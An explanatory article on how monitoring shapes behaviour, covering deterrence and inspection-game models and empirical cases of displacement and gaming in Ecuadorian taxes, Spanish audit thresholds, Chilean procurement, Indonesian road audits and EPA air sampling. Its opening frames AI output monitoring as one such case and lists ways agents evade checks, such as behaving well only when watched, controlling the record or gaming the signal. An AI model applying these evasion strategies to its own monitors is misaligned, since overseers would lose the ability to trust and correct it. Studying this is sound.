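# How monitoring changes the behaviour it monitors: audits, inspections, body cameras, document review and AI output monitoring

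## How monitoring deters, and how agents can respond to it

Monitoring is the observation of conduct on behalf of someone with a stake in it. Tax authorities audit returns, environmental agencies sample the air near factories, police departments fit cameras to officers' uniforms, and AI companies run programs that check their models' output. People and systems are usually monitored in the hope that they will behave better, and they often do. But they may instead continue the misconduct at a place, at a time or in a form that the observer does not reach. These two outcomes are hard to tell apart because both produce a cleaner record.

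In economists' terms, the agent is the person, firm or AI system whose conduct is at issue, and the principal is the party on whose behalf someone watches the agent, such as a tax authority, a city or an AI developer. The monitor is whatever does the watching and reports back, such as an auditor, a sensor, a camera, a reviewer or a program. Principals need monitors because they see some of the results of the agent's conduct but not the conduct itself, a problem economists call hidden action. For example, a city that pays a firm to haul waste can see that the bins are empty, but not whether the truck took the waste to the landfill or to a ditch.

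### The deterrence condition

The standard account of why monitoring works goes back to the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, put aside theories of inherited traits and psychological inadequacy and assumed that a person commits an offence when the expected utility of doing so exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. For an agent who cares only about the average outcome in money, this reduces to a short condition. The agent violates the rule when

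gain > probability of detection × penalty.

Tipping a load into a ditch saves the waste hauler $200 in landfill fees, and the fine for dumping is $1,000. If the city catches one dumped load in ten, the expected penalty is $100 and dumping saves money; at three in ten, the expected penalty is $300 and dumping loses money. The break-even detection probability is 200/1,000, or 20%. The expected penalty depends on the chance of being caught, which can be well below the chance of being inspected. If inspectors check a quarter of all loads but miss one in five of the dumpings they check (false negatives), the detection probability is 20%, not 25%.

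Because the probability of detection and the size of the fine multiply, a principal can lower one and raise the other without changing the expected penalty. A $4,000 fine at a 5% detection rate carries the same expected penalty as a $1,000 fine at 20%, and the city needs only a quarter of the inspections. Becker showed that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy for society is to push the probability of conviction towards zero and raise the fine to match. An agent who dislikes risk fears a rare, heavy fine more than a frequent, light one with the same expected penalty, while an agent who enjoys risk responds more to the probability. Becker cited estimates for seven felonies in the United States in which the probability of conviction usually had the larger effect on offending, and took them as a sign that offenders like risk. That inference depends on the rest of the model,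 because offenders who gave little thought to the size of a punishment would produce the same pattern.

In *Income tax evasion*, Allingham and Sandmo (1972) applied the idea to taxes. They treated a tax return as an investment decision in which declared income is the safe asset and hidden income the risky one. Sandmo's later survey of the field, *An Evasive Topic*, shows that in this model a taxpayer hides at least some income whenever the tax rate exceeds the detection probability times the penalty rate. If the penalty rate is twice the tax rate, this happens whenever the detection probability is below one half. Realistic audit rates are well below 10%, so the model seems to predict that almost everybody cheats, which critics have held against it.

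Sandmo has three replies. Taxpayers act on the detection probability they believe in, which may be far above the true audit rate. Some also have a conscience, which works like an extra tax on evasion, so cheating must offer a larger expected gain before it looks worthwhile. In most Western countries, employers also report wages directly to the tax authority, so an employee who understates a salary is virtually certain to be found out. This last reply matters beyond tax, because it means the same taxpayer can face a detection probability close to 1 on one line of the return and a very low one on another.

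### The inspection game

So far the detection probability has been a fixed number. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, argued that this is a mistake, which he called the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. The chance of rain doesn't depend on whether people stay at home, but police adjust their patrols in response to whether people speed. An analyst therefore has to work out the behaviour of both sides together. Game theorists call a model that does this an inspection game. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, trace the field from arms-control problems in the 1960s to auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

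Suppose an inspection costs the city $50 and always catches a dumped load, and each catch saves the city $500 in clean-up costs. The fine goes to the national treasury. If the city always inspects, the hauler never dumps, and the inspections waste money. If the city then stops inspecting, the hauler dumps, and inspecting becomes worthwhile again. No pair of fixed choices is stable. Both sides randomise in the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Each side's rate must leave the other indifferent between its two options, because otherwise the other would always choose the better one.

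The hauler is indifferent between violating and complying when the inspection rate equals the gain from a violation divided by the penalty, which is 200/1,000, or 20%. The city is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when the violation rate equals the cost of an inspection divided by the value of a catch, which is 50/500, or 10%.

If the fine doubles to $2,000, the equilibrium inspection rate falls to 10%, but the violation rate stays at 10% because the fine does not appear in its formula. Tsebelis proved this for the general two-by-two game and described the adjustment that leads there. At first, the higher fine frightens people into compliance. The police then notice that patrols catch nobody and cut back, and violations climb to their old level. Paying people to comply also reduces enforcement without reducing offences. Lowering the violation rate requires changing the inspector's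 payoffs. If the city could inspect for $25, for example, the rate would fall to 5%.

As evidence, Tsebelis cited a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, in which Daniel Nagin judged the research too weak to confirm that penalties deter crime. This is weak evidence, because poor data would leave the question open even if penalties did deter crime. In the estimates that Becker cited, heavier punishment went with fewer offences.

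The result depends on the assumption that the inspector cannot commit to an inspection rate and instead decides each time whether a visit is worth its cost. Suppose the city commits to inspecting 21% of loads. Dumping now loses the hauler $10 on average, so a calculating hauler stops, and the city spends $10.50 per load on inspections. In the equilibrium without commitment, the city's expected loss is $50 per load, whether it pays for an inspection or takes a one-in-ten chance of a $500 clean-up. With commitment, a higher fine also helps, since a $2,000 fine lets the city deter dumping by inspecting only 11% of loads. Tsebelis considered a police force that moves first and arrived at the same equilibrium, but only because he let the police relax again once violations had stopped. Commitment also affects when a principal should announce its checks.

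A less obvious assumption is that the fine doesn't affect the inspector's payoffs. If the city kept the $1,000, each violation it caught would be worth $1,500 to it, and the violation rate would be about 3%. Doubling the fine would then lower the rate to 2%.

The model drew immediate objections in *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990), an exchange in the journal that had published the original article. Bianco argued for a repeated game instead of a single encounter, and Ordeshook argued that two players are too few. Repetition matters because an inspector who will meet the same agents again has a reason to keep inspecting after violations fall, if only to protect a reputation for doing so. Repetition is therefore another way to commit the inspector to inspecting. The surprising result is best read as a warning about inspectors who are free to relax, as many real inspectors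 are.

### Agents with more than one margin

In both models the agent either breaks the rule or keeps it. Real agents have several margins, or things they can adjust separately, such as reported revenue, reported costs, or the day on which a factory pollutes. Becker noted in a footnote that the number of offences of one kind also depends on the probability and severity of punishment for competing offences, and that offenders do substitute among them. Tsebelis also sketched a game with many crimes and a police force that can divide its time among them. He concluded that changing the penalties does not alter criminals' mix of activities unless it leads them to choose from a different set. Displacement, in which misconduct falls where someone monitors it and rises where nobody does, belongs to that exception.

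The hauler could also cheat in a second way, by taking a load of industrial waste to the landfill and declaring it as household waste. This saves $80 in fees, and nobody checks declarations. When the city catches 10% of dumped loads, dumping is worth $100 on average and misdeclaring is worth $80, so the hauler dumps. When the city raises the detection rate to 30%, dumping is worth minus $100 on average. Misdeclaring is still worth $80 and honest disposal is worth nothing, so the hauler misdeclares. The deterrence condition now holds for dumping, but full compliance requires the expected penalty to exceed the gain for every way of cheating open to the agent.

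Displacement is not inevitable. It occurs in this example because a hauler can dump a load in the ditch or take it through the gate under a false label, but not both, so each form of cheating substitutes for the other. A hauler that also underpays its drivers has no reason to underpay them more because inspectors are watching the ditches. The second form of cheating is also usually less attractive, or the agent would have used it first, so an agent may stop cheating instead of switching. A hauler whose guilt about any kind of cheating offsets $90 of gain would dump at the lower detection rate, for a net benefit of $10, and would turn honest at the higher one.

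An agent facing a new check has roughly these responses open to it:

- Comply: the hauler takes every load to the landfill and declares it correctly.
- Shift to another margin: it stops dumping and starts misdeclaring, much as firms in Ecuador raised their reported costs after the tax authority queried their reported revenue.
- Comply only while measured: it uses the landfill on days when inspectors are out and the ditch on other days.
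- Control the record: it switches off the truck's location tracker before driving to the ditch.
- Reshape the signal: it leaves the tracker on, stops at the landfill gate for long enough to register a visit, and dumps the load afterwards.
- Quit the activity: it gives up hauling waste.

Stopping at the gate is a case of gaming, which means satisfying the measure without doing what it stands for. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once it is used for control, in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that the Reserve Bank of Australia credits with the first reference to "Goodhart's Law". The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) that the more weight a quantitative indicator carries in social decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it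 should track. His example was the school achievement test, which is a fair guide to learning under ordinary teaching but a poor one when the scores become the goal. Similarly, landfill visits are good evidence of proper disposal until the hauler's contract depends on them.

### The displacement share

The displacement share measures how much of an apparent improvement is lost to misconduct moving elsewhere. It is the rise in unmonitored misconduct divided by the fall in monitored misconduct. A share of 0 means that no misconduct moved and the whole reduction is a gain, and a share of 1 means that the rise elsewhere cancels the reduction.

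Here are invented monthly figures for a town that starts to inspect its ditches but not its landfill declarations:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loads dumped (monitored) | 100 | 40 | −60 |
| Loads misdeclared (unmonitored) | 20 | 65 | +45 |
| All violations | 120 | 105 | −15 |

The displacement share is 45/60, or 0.75. An official who looks only at the ditches will report that violations fell by 60%, when they actually fell by 12.5%.

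Both changes should be measured against what would have happened without the inspections. If misdeclared loads also rose by 15 in a similar town that inspected nothing, while dumping there held steady, the inspections account for only 30 of the 45 extra loads and the share drops to 0.5. Counting violations can also mislead when some do more harm than others. If a misdeclared load of industrial waste does twice the damage of a dumped one, the figures in the table give a share of 90/60, or 1.5, and the inspections have made the town worse off. The share can even be negative, when a check on one margin deters violations on the others too. It doesn't account for agents who quit. If half the haulers left the trade, dumping would fall and no other violation would rise to offset it, so the share would look good even though waste was going uncollected.

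The numerator is the hardest part to estimate because it counts misconduct that, by definition, the monitor does not observe. Estimating it requires an independent measurement of the real outcome, one that the agent is neither rewarded on nor able to influence. In the invented town, a research team might open a random sample of loads after the landfill has accepted them, and its findings would not affect any hauler's fines or contract.

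## Moving misconduct to what the auditor does not check

The waste hauler in the invented town switched from dumping to misdeclaring because one form of cheating could replace the other. How far an agent switches depends on how easily one option can replace another. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom worked this out in 1991 in their multitask model, which dealt with ordinary work rather than cheating.

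### Two tasks that compete for effort

A teacher divides her effort between preparing pupils for a test (e1) and everything else they should learn (e2). The school can measure only the test results, and it pays her a bonus b for each unit of effort on them. She values each unit of the other work at v, out of professional pride. Effort also tires her, and an hour on one task makes an hour on the other harder. In a simple version of the model she chooses e1 and e2 to maximise

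b·e1 + v·e2 − ½e1² − ½e2² − k·e1·e2.

The number k lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly the two tasks compete. Holmström and Milgrom also allowed for luck in the test results and for a teacher who dislikes risk. Both affect how large a bonus the school should offer, but not how the teacher divides her effort once she knows the bonus.

She adds effort to each task until the last unit costs her as much as it brings in, which gives b = e1 + k·e2 for the test and v = e2 + k·e1 for the rest. Solving the two equations gives

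e1 = (b − k·v) / (1 − k²)

e2 = (v − k·b) / (1 − k²).

The bonus appears in the second line with a minus sign. If k is 0.5 and both b and v are 1, she puts 0.67 units into each task. If the school raises the bonus to 1.5, test preparation doubles to 1.33 and the other teaching halves to 0.33. At a bonus of 2, she gives up the other teaching. Each extra unit of test preparation reduces the other teaching by k units, here half a unit, so a school that values the other teaching more than twice as highly as test preparation loses by raising the bonus. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do best with weak incentives, or a flat wage, when an important part of the job is not measured.

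The same arithmetic applies to a taxpayer who can misreport on two lines of a return, where e1 is honesty about revenue and e2 is honesty about costs. A new check on revenue works like a larger bonus on e1, and k is the displacement share.

### Revenue and costs on Ecuadorian tax returns

A company's profit tax depends on revenue minus costs, so hiding a dollar of revenue saves as much tax as inventing a dollar of cost. In theory, the two are close to perfect substitutes.

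Ecuador's tax authority can check firms' revenue cheaply using what economists call third-party information. Firms that want to deduct their purchases must list each supplier and the amount they paid, so the authority can add up what a firm's customers have listed. It can also use card sales, customs records and bank records. In 2011 and 2012 the authority used this information on a large scale for the first time. It sent almost 8,000 notices to firms whose declared revenue for 2008, 2009 or 2010 fell short of the third-party figure, asking them to file amended returns.

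Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, compared each firm's last return before the notice with its return afterwards. The trading year was long over, so firms could change only what they reported, not what they had bought or sold. Firms that received no notice almost never amended their old returns, so it is reasonable to attribute the changes to the notices.

Only 19% of the firms notified about 2008 filed an amended return, as did 11% for 2009 and 16% for 2010. About 7% of the emails bounced, which is too few to explain why most firms did not respond. Under Ecuadorian law, the authority could prosecute a firm for failing to amend only if an official had delivered the notice by hand. It could not afford to do that, so it was in no position to punish the thousands of firms it had caught. Firms with large gaps were about as likely to ignore the notice as firms with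 small ones.

The firms that did respond seem to have conceded what they believed the authority already knew. The notices for 2009 and 2010 gave the authority's revenue figure, and 36% of the firms that amended their returns matched it exactly. Firms that raised their declared revenue did so by 93 cents for each dollar of the gap between their figure and the authority's. The notices for 2008 mentioned a gap without giving its size. Only 6% of amending firms matched the authority's figure after those notices, and the average increase was 36 cents per dollar. Customers' lists miss most cash sales to consumers, so the authority's figure is a minimum, and even the firms that matched it exactly may have had more to declare.

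They also raised their reported costs, by 96 cents for each dollar of added revenue.

Carrillo and colleagues reproduce a sample notice that helps show the effect on a single return. The firm had declared revenue of $190,500, but the authority had calculated $255,300, a gap of $64,800. Suppose the firm had declared costs of $180,500. Ecuadorian companies had to pay 15% of profit to their employees and a 25% tax on the remainder, so the tax came to 21.25% of profit.

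| | Original return | Amended, costs unchanged | Amended, costs up 96 cents per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $190,500 | $255,300 | $255,300 |
| Costs | $180,500 | $180,500 | $242,708 |
| Profit | $10,000 | $74,800 | $12,592 |
| Tax | $2,125 | $15,895 | $2,676 |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 5.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |

The firm has closed the whole revenue gap, but the authority collects an extra $551 instead of $13,770. The national totals look similar. Amending firms would have owed about $23 million more if they had matched the third-party revenue and left the other lines of their returns unchanged, but the authority collected about $2 million.

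An offset of 96 cents does not by itself prove fraud. A shop that earns four cents of profit on each dollar of sales, and that honestly forgot to report some sales, would also have forgotten 96 cents of costs per dollar. Carrillo and colleagues give several reasons to doubt this explanation. Of the firms that adjusted their revenue, 38% had originally declared none, which is hard to do by accident. Forgotten business should also be about as profitable as the business a firm remembered, but the profit rates on the added and original parts of the return were uncorrelated (−0.01). Firms also tended to report the new costs in categories that are hard for officials to verify, most often "Other Administrative Costs".

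This evidence makes widespread forgetfulness unlikely, but it can't show how much of the added cost was invented, because Carrillo and colleagues had no independent measure of what the firms had really spent. They claim only that some of it was probably invented. The displacement share was 0.96 if all the new costs were false, and lower if some were genuine costs that firms had earlier left out. In either case, the notices barely changed taxable profit.

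### When the offset is large

An earlier version of *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2014) gives the condition for a complete offset. Suppose that the chance of an audit and the size of the penalty depend on revenue and costs only through the profit a firm reports. Before the notice arrives, the firm has weighed the tax it saves against the risk it runs and chosen to report a profit of, say, $10,000. The notice forces it to declare more revenue but doesn't change that trade-off, so the firm raises its reported costs by the same amount and reports $10,000 again.

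In the 2017 version, the chance of an audit depends on profit as a share of revenue, because tax officials told the researchers that they look at this rate when they choose whom to audit. Firm owners and accountants said they watch it too. A full offset is now slightly risky because it lowers the rate. The firm in the table would report a profit of $10,000 on revenue of $255,300, and its profit rate would drop from 5.2% to 3.9%. It may prefer to report more profit to keep the rate up. How much more depends on how sharply the audit risk rises as the rate falls. Where audits are rare, the risk hardly rises and the offset is nearly complete.

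Third-party information does not stop firms from overstating their costs. Suppliers' records show the minimum a firm spent, so officials can use them to catch a firm that declares too little spending. But a firm that claims more than its suppliers listed may have real expenses that nobody else reported. An official can find out only by going through the firm's books in person, the expensive work that third-party checks were supposed to replace.

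The model also accounts for Carrillo and colleagues' finding that, among all Ecuadorian companies, 26% of returns declared costs below the third-party figure. Understating costs alone would usually raise a firm's tax bill, but if auditors look for low profit rates, a firm can understate its revenue and costs together and report a small business with a healthy margin. Many of these firms owed no tax and so had little reason to list every cost, but the pattern also appeared in 5% of returns with a positive tax bill.

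Studies outside Ecuador have found similar shifts. Carrillo and colleagues cite Dean Yang's 2008 study of Philippine customs, which found that when enforcement tightened against one way of avoiding duty, importers switched to another. Later work found that firms in Armenia, Ethiopia and China responded to pressure to declare more revenue by declaring much higher costs.

### Ghost firms and their clients

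When a tax authority starts asking for proof of costs, it creates demand for false proof. Ghost firms, which exist only on paper, meet this demand by issuing receipts for goods that nobody delivered, so that their clients can deduct the supposed purchases. These receipts defeat the third-party check because the firm that appears to confirm the purchase is itself fake.

*Ghosting the Tax Authority* (Carrillo, Donaldson and colleagues, 2023) studied 811 ghost firms identified by Ecuador's tax authority. The authority looked for companies that declared little or no income although other firms listed them as large suppliers. It tried to contact them, published the names of those it could not find, and removed from the list any that proved they existed. Between 2010 and 2015, about one firm in ten claimed at least one deduction from a ghost on the final list, and the false receipts totalled $2.1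 billion. Use of ghost receipts rose with firm size, except at the very top, and with owners' income, and the clients were mostly not small traders on the edge of the formal economy.

The receipts also followed patterns that suggest deliberate planning by the clients:

- Firms recorded more than twice as many ghost purchases in December as in an average month of the first half of the year. By then they know roughly what profit they have to hide.
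- In 6.5% of ghost purchases the amount before tax was a multiple of $500, compared with 0.7% of the same firms' ordinary purchases.
- Many receipts came to just under $5,000, the level above which Ecuadorian firms must pay through a bank and leave a trace.

Tax authorities can look for patterns like these automatically. Carrillo and colleagues point to a machine-learning program that Mittal, Reich and Mahajan built in 2018 to identify ghost firms from tax returns. The Ecuadorian authority did not know of the patterns when it drew up its list, so clients had no reason to avoid them. A client that expected a program to flag round sums in December could ask for a receipt of $4,873 in March at no extra cost. Ghost firms would find it harder to disguise the mismatch that the authority did use, between their apparent and declared sales, because they would have to pay tax on any sales they declared.

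Pursuing ghost firms accomplishes little, since their registered owners may be dead, victims of identity theft, or other shell companies, and a new ghost can quickly replace an old one. In 2016 the authority turned to the ghosts' clients instead, sending 2,382 notices to 1,589 incorporated firms. Each notice set out the costs the firm had claimed, the costs the authority accepted, and the difference. Within 90 days, about a quarter of the notices led to an amended return that claimed lower non-labour costs.

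Firms that amended in this way cut those costs by 98 cents for each disputed dollar. They offset part of this cut by raising other costs, chiefly labour, inventory and financial expenses, so their total costs fell by 72 cents. The displacement share is therefore about 0.27 (26 cents out of 98), compared with 0.96 for the revenue notices. These firms' declared tax rose by $20.6 million, or 81%, from their original declarations.

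The dollar totals of the two campaigns are not comparable, because the authority chose clients with large false deductions the second time. The offset rates are a fairer comparison, and Carrillo and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the difference. A firm that loses a deduction could bring its reported profit back to the level it wanted by hiding the same amount of revenue. But its business customers report what they buy from it, so the authority may discover the hidden revenue. The first campaign had targeted revenue, which was easy to check, and left firms free to inflate their deductions. In the second, the authority challenged particular deductions, while third-party information already made revenue hard to hide.

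The clients were also established businesses that could not disappear as the ghost firms did, and they closed at about the same rate whether or not they received a notice. The study does not establish whether they later bought receipts from new ghost firms. The amended returns covered past years, and Carrillo and colleagues acknowledge that firms might adapt to a repeated campaign by retiring ghost firms sooner.

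### Staying below the threshold

Agents can also influence whether they are closely monitored. Many authorities concentrate on large firms and define "large" by a number that the firm itself reports. In Spain, a special unit monitors firms that report more than €6 million in revenue. These firms face more frequent audits and more demands for information (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2013, *Firms' Responses to Tax Enforcement Strategies*).

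If firms ignored the €6 million line, the number of firms would decline smoothly as revenue rises. Economists estimate that smooth curve from the firms further from the line on either side, then count how many more firms report revenue just below the line than the curve predicts. They call this method bunching analysis. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez assembled a Spanish dataset that is well suited to it, with 285,570 firms that reported revenue between €3 million and €9 million from 1995 to 2007. The dataset covers more than 80% of registered businesses in that range.

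They found a clear excess of firms just under the threshold. In the 2013 version, they estimated that the largest firm that still finds it worthwhile to stay below the threshold cuts its reported revenue by up to 7.5%. Such a firm would report just under €6 million instead of about €6.5 million.

Clustering below a threshold does not show whether firms hid sales or turned customers away. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018) report in the published version of *Under the Radar* that the clustering was stronger in sectors whose transactions leave more of a paper trail. They take this as a sign that monitoring and traceable records reinforce each other. An auditor can find more when there are invoices to compare, so a firm with well-documented dealings has more to gain by avoiding the auditor.

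The Spanish firms, like the Ecuadorian firms that understated their costs, learned which number attracted the auditor's attention and adjusted it. In Spain the authority loses more than the tax on the hidden revenue, because the firm also avoids closer checks on the rest of its return.

### Public buyers in Chile

The taxpayers wanted to keep money they owed, but audits in Chile changed the behaviour of officials who may have wanted only a clean report.

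Chilean public bodies such as hospitals, schools and ministries can buy goods in two main ways. In an auction, the buyer publishes its criteria in advance and any qualified firm may bid. In a direct contract, the buyer picks a supplier, often based on a single quote, and must give one of 21 permitted reasons for not holding an auction. The government had been urging officials to hold more auctions. The national comptroller, which audits public purchasing, expected that if its audits affected the choice at all, they would also lead to more auctions.

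Comptrollers choose which bodies to audit for reasons that also affect how those bodies buy, so comparing audited bodies with the rest would not reveal the effect of audits. *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2023) avoids this problem by using the comptroller's selection rules for 2011 and 2012. For bodies it considered medium-risk, the comptroller calculated an "importance score" from budget, staff, assets and other signs of size. It then divided the range of scores into three equal bands and audited more of the bodies in the higher bands.

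A hospital that scores just above a cutoff is almost the same as one that scores just below it. Neither could aim for a particular side, because public bodies did not know that the score existed and the comptroller set the cutoffs only after calculating all the scores. If purchasing changes abruptly at the cutoff, the likely cause is the one thing that also changes abruptly there, the chance of an audit. This method is called a regression discontinuity design. The Chilean version is a "fuzzy" one because crossing the cutoff raised the chance of an audit by 16 to 19 percentage points instead of from 0 to 100%. The effect of an audit is then

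(change in purchasing at the cutoff) / (change in the share audited at the cutoff).

The share of spending that went through auctions fell by 7 to 9 percentage points at the cutoff, and the share in direct contracts rose by 6 to 8. Dividing the fall in auctions by the change in the audit rate would mean that an audit moved 38 to 49 points of spending out of auctions, which is implausibly large when auctions accounted for 64% of all spending. Gerardino and colleagues advise against relying on that figure because the jump in the audit rate is measured too imprecisely to divide by. The direction of the effect is more certain, because it appears across their specifications, it starts only in the year of the audit, and changes in what the bodies bought or how much they spent do not explain it.

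More than half of the increase in direct contracts came from purchases justified as emergencies. This justification is the easiest for officials to abuse, because an auditor who arrives a year later can seldom tell whether a purchase was urgent, and officials can make almost any purchase urgent by delaying it long enough.

#### Why auctions became less attractive

The comptroller's routine records listed the faults that auditors found but not the checks they made. At the researchers' request, it carried out 18 additional audits in 2015, covering 105 contracts, and recorded every check. In these audits, the two procedures differed greatly.

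| Average per contract | Auction | Direct contract |
|---|---|---|
| Checks | about 51 | about 19 |
| Infractions found | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Chance of a formal follow-up investigation | 24% | 12% |

Auditors found infractions in about 9% of checks for both auctions and direct contracts, so officials who ran auctions were no more careless. An auction has more steps, each with its own line in the audit protocol, so an official who makes mistakes at a constant rate will have more infractions in an auction. By choosing a direct contract, the official can cut the expected number of infractions from 4.5 to 1.8 without taking any more care.

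Auctions might also have attracted more checks because they involved larger or more complicated purchases. Gerardino and colleagues controlled for the amount and the type of product, and the gap in the number of checks stayed at about 32. They also found that about 90% of the gap arose when the buyer chose a supplier, a stage that differs between the two procedures, rather than during delivery, which is much the same for both. The comptroller did not assign contracts to procedures at random, so some hidden difference could remain, but to explain the gap it would have to affect the choice of supplier and have almost no effect on delivery.

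This can change behaviour only if officials expect infractions to harm them. Few of the 213 purchasing officers who answered a survey thought it very likely that an infraction would lead to dismissal, demotion or prosecution. They worried more about reprimands, their careers and their professional standing, and 73% rated the overall consequences as at least as bad as losing 5% of their salary. Audited bodies were no less likely to face an audit the following year, and officers knew it, which counts against the explanation that officials relaxed because a recent audit made another less likely. Audits are also unlikely to have caused real emergencies by taking up officials' time, since the median officer spent five hours on the whole process.

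A direct contract, unlike an invented cost, is legal and sometimes sensible. Gerardino and colleagues acknowledge research in which officials with more discretion bought better or more cheaply, particularly in countries with capable administrations. Other results suggest that the shift to direct contracts in Chile did harm. Purchases moved mainly from auctions with more than three bidders to contracts that required only one quote. Large firms, firms from other regions and suppliers who had not sold to the same body before became less likely to win. Among goods sold in clear units such as litres or kilograms, prices rose by an estimated 10% to 15% for the half of products where auctions had declined most. The researchers could compare prices only for goods sold in such units, which made up about 2% of spending.

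The multitask model fits this case well if avoiding mistakes takes the place of producing output. The audit imposed a heavier expected penalty on auctions than on direct contracts, and officials moved towards direct contracts. The remedy is therefore to make the expected penalty similar for both. A comptroller could check a random sample of the steps in each auction, scrutinise claims of emergency more closely, or more frequently audit bodies that rely heavily on direct contracts.

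### Road building in Indonesia

Neither the Ecuadorian nor the Spanish researchers had an independent check on the real outcome, but Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, obtained one by digging up roads.

Olken worked with 608 Javanese villages, each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel under a national programme. Elected village teams bought the materials and hired the workers, and could steal by billing for rocks that never arrived or for labour that villagers had given free. The government's audit agency normally inspected about 4% of projects. He randomly chose some subdistricts in which the agency would audit every road in the study, and the villages there learned this before construction began. The auditors would read their findings aloud at an open village meeting.

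After construction, and separately from the audits, engineers dug ten core samples in each road to estimate how much material it contained. Surveyors asked local suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken then compared the estimated cost with the amount the village reported. Some sand blows off trucks and some gravel sinks into the ground even when nobody steals, so he also built four short test roads with known quantities of material to measure these losses.

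In villages with the usual audit risk, 27.7% of reported spending on the road was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that were certain of an audit. Olken put the reduction at about eight percentage points, or 30% of the missing money, though its size and statistical strength vary somewhat with the method of estimation. The threat of an audit seems to have caused the reduction, since villages that had already received one visit during construction did no better than those still waiting for theirs.

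A fifth of the money still disappeared in villages that were certain to be audited. The auditors reported problems in 90% of villages, but these were mostly procedural faults, such as missing receipts or unwritten tenders. Such faults were more common where more money was missing, so the auditors were looking in the right places, but a missing receipt doesn't prove theft. Punishment was again far from certain, even when an audit was guaranteed. Olken estimates that about 6% of spending was missing in audited villages where the head faced an election within two years and so had more to lose from a bad report.

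The auditors examined the accounts and the construction site. They did not check who was hired to build the road or whether the workers were related to the officials in charge. In audited villages, the number of jobs for officials' relatives rose. J-PAL, a research network that summarises policy experiments, describes this as a shift to nepotism, which is harder to detect in an audit. Olken is more cautious and calls it suggestive evidence that one form of corruption replaced another. A team that feared an audit might also have hired relatives because it trusted them to work hard.

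### Partial and nearly complete displacement

Even if all of those jobs were favours, the Indonesian audits produced a net gain, whereas the Ecuadorian revenue notices produced almost none. The two cases differ in how much the unchecked form of misconduct was worth to the people being monitored and in how much of it they could do.

An Ecuadorian firm could simply overstate its costs on the tax form. Each false dollar of costs cancelled a dollar of extra revenue, the firm kept the whole tax saving, and the form did not limit the amount. For an Indonesian official, a job for a cousin was a poor substitute for stolen money, because the wage went to the cousin, who had to spend days carrying rocks to earn it. The number of jobs was also limited, because unskilled labour made up only about 20% of reported spending on the road.

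The accounts were also less flexible in Indonesia, where a village had to report spending equal to its grant and so could not cover a shortfall by claiming higher total costs. It could move false claims from one line to another, for example from gravel to wages, but the auditors inspected both the books and the road. Olken measured materials and wages together, so his eight-point estimate already accounts for any movement between them.

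This also limits how much of the savings the jobs for relatives could have offset. Olken's engineers estimated the labour each road required, so wages for relatives who never turned up would have counted as missing spending. The remaining loss comes from relatives who did real work that a more deserving or more capable villager might have done. That loss would have to equal about two-fifths of all spending on unskilled labour to cancel the savings. Hiring the wrong people to carry gravel seems unlikely to cost that much, although the villagers who missed out on the work still lost wages, which a measure based on the road's cost does not count.

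A second experiment in the same villages tested monitoring by the villagers themselves. Olken had hundreds of invitations distributed for the meetings where project teams accounted for their spending, so that ordinary villagers would attend and not only the village head's supporters. Missing labour spending fell substantially, but missing materials spending did not change. Villagers had a personal interest in their own wages, but each could leave it to others to check the materials. The teams apparently did not steal more materials to make up for stealing less in wages. But materials accounted for about three-quarters of total spending, so the invitations had little effect on the overall loss.

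## Complying only when and where inspectors measure

The Ecuadorian firms needed another way to cheat after the tax authority blocked the first. An agent that knows when or where the monitor is looking can keep cheating the same way at other times or places.

The deterrence condition still applies, but the probability that matters is the chance of being caught that the agent faces when it acts. The waste hauler from the earlier example gains $200 by dumping a load and is fined $1,000 if caught. Suppose inspectors work one day in four and catch every load dumped that day. If the hauler cannot tell which days those are, the expected penalty is $250 every day and it never dumps. If the city publishes the dates, the expected penalty is $1,000 on inspection days and nothing on the others, so the hauler dumps on three days out of four, however large the fine.

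A rough clue about when inspections will happen can weaken them almost as much as a calendar of the dates. Suppose the driver passes the inspectors' depot each morning, and their van is gone on 90% of inspection days and 10% of other days. The van is there on 70% of all mornings, and the chance of an inspection on those mornings is only 3.6% (0.025/0.70). The expected penalty is then $36, so the hauler dumps. Inspectors catch this dumping on 2.5% of all days, and the city would have to raise the fine above $5,600 to stop it.

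### Air samples on one day in six

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on particles in outdoor air and uses monitor readings to decide whether each county meets them. If a county fails, new factories there must install the cleanest technology available, whatever it costs, and the area can lose federal highway money. Monitoring is expensive because staff have to collect filters and send them to a laboratory. The EPA estimated that a site cost about $41,000 a year with daily sampling and $21,000 with sampling every six days. Between 2001 and 2013, 42% of particle monitors ran on the six-day schedule, and the EPA published each year's sampling dates in advance.

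Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to check the five unmonitored days in each six-day cycle. NASA's Terra satellite passes over at about 10:30 each morning and measures how much sunlight airborne particles block, in 10-kilometre squares. Near 1,193 monitoring sites, the air was about equally dirty on all five unmonitored days and cleaner on the monitored day. The average gap was 1.6%, similar to the difference between weekdays and weekends.

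Ordinary cycles of activity are unlikely to explain this gap. Factories and traffic follow a seven-day week, so a six-day schedule falls equally often on each day of it. Measurement error is also an unlikely explanation. A satellite measures the whole column of air and is less exact than a monitor on the ground, but there is no reason for its errors to follow the EPA's calendar. Nobody had a reason to create a gap around monitors that ran every day, or around more than 800 monitors that followed the six-day calendar but measured pollutants without a legal limit, and Zou found none in either group. At 490 sites where the EPA's six-day monitoring ended, a gap of about 2.1% closed afterwards.

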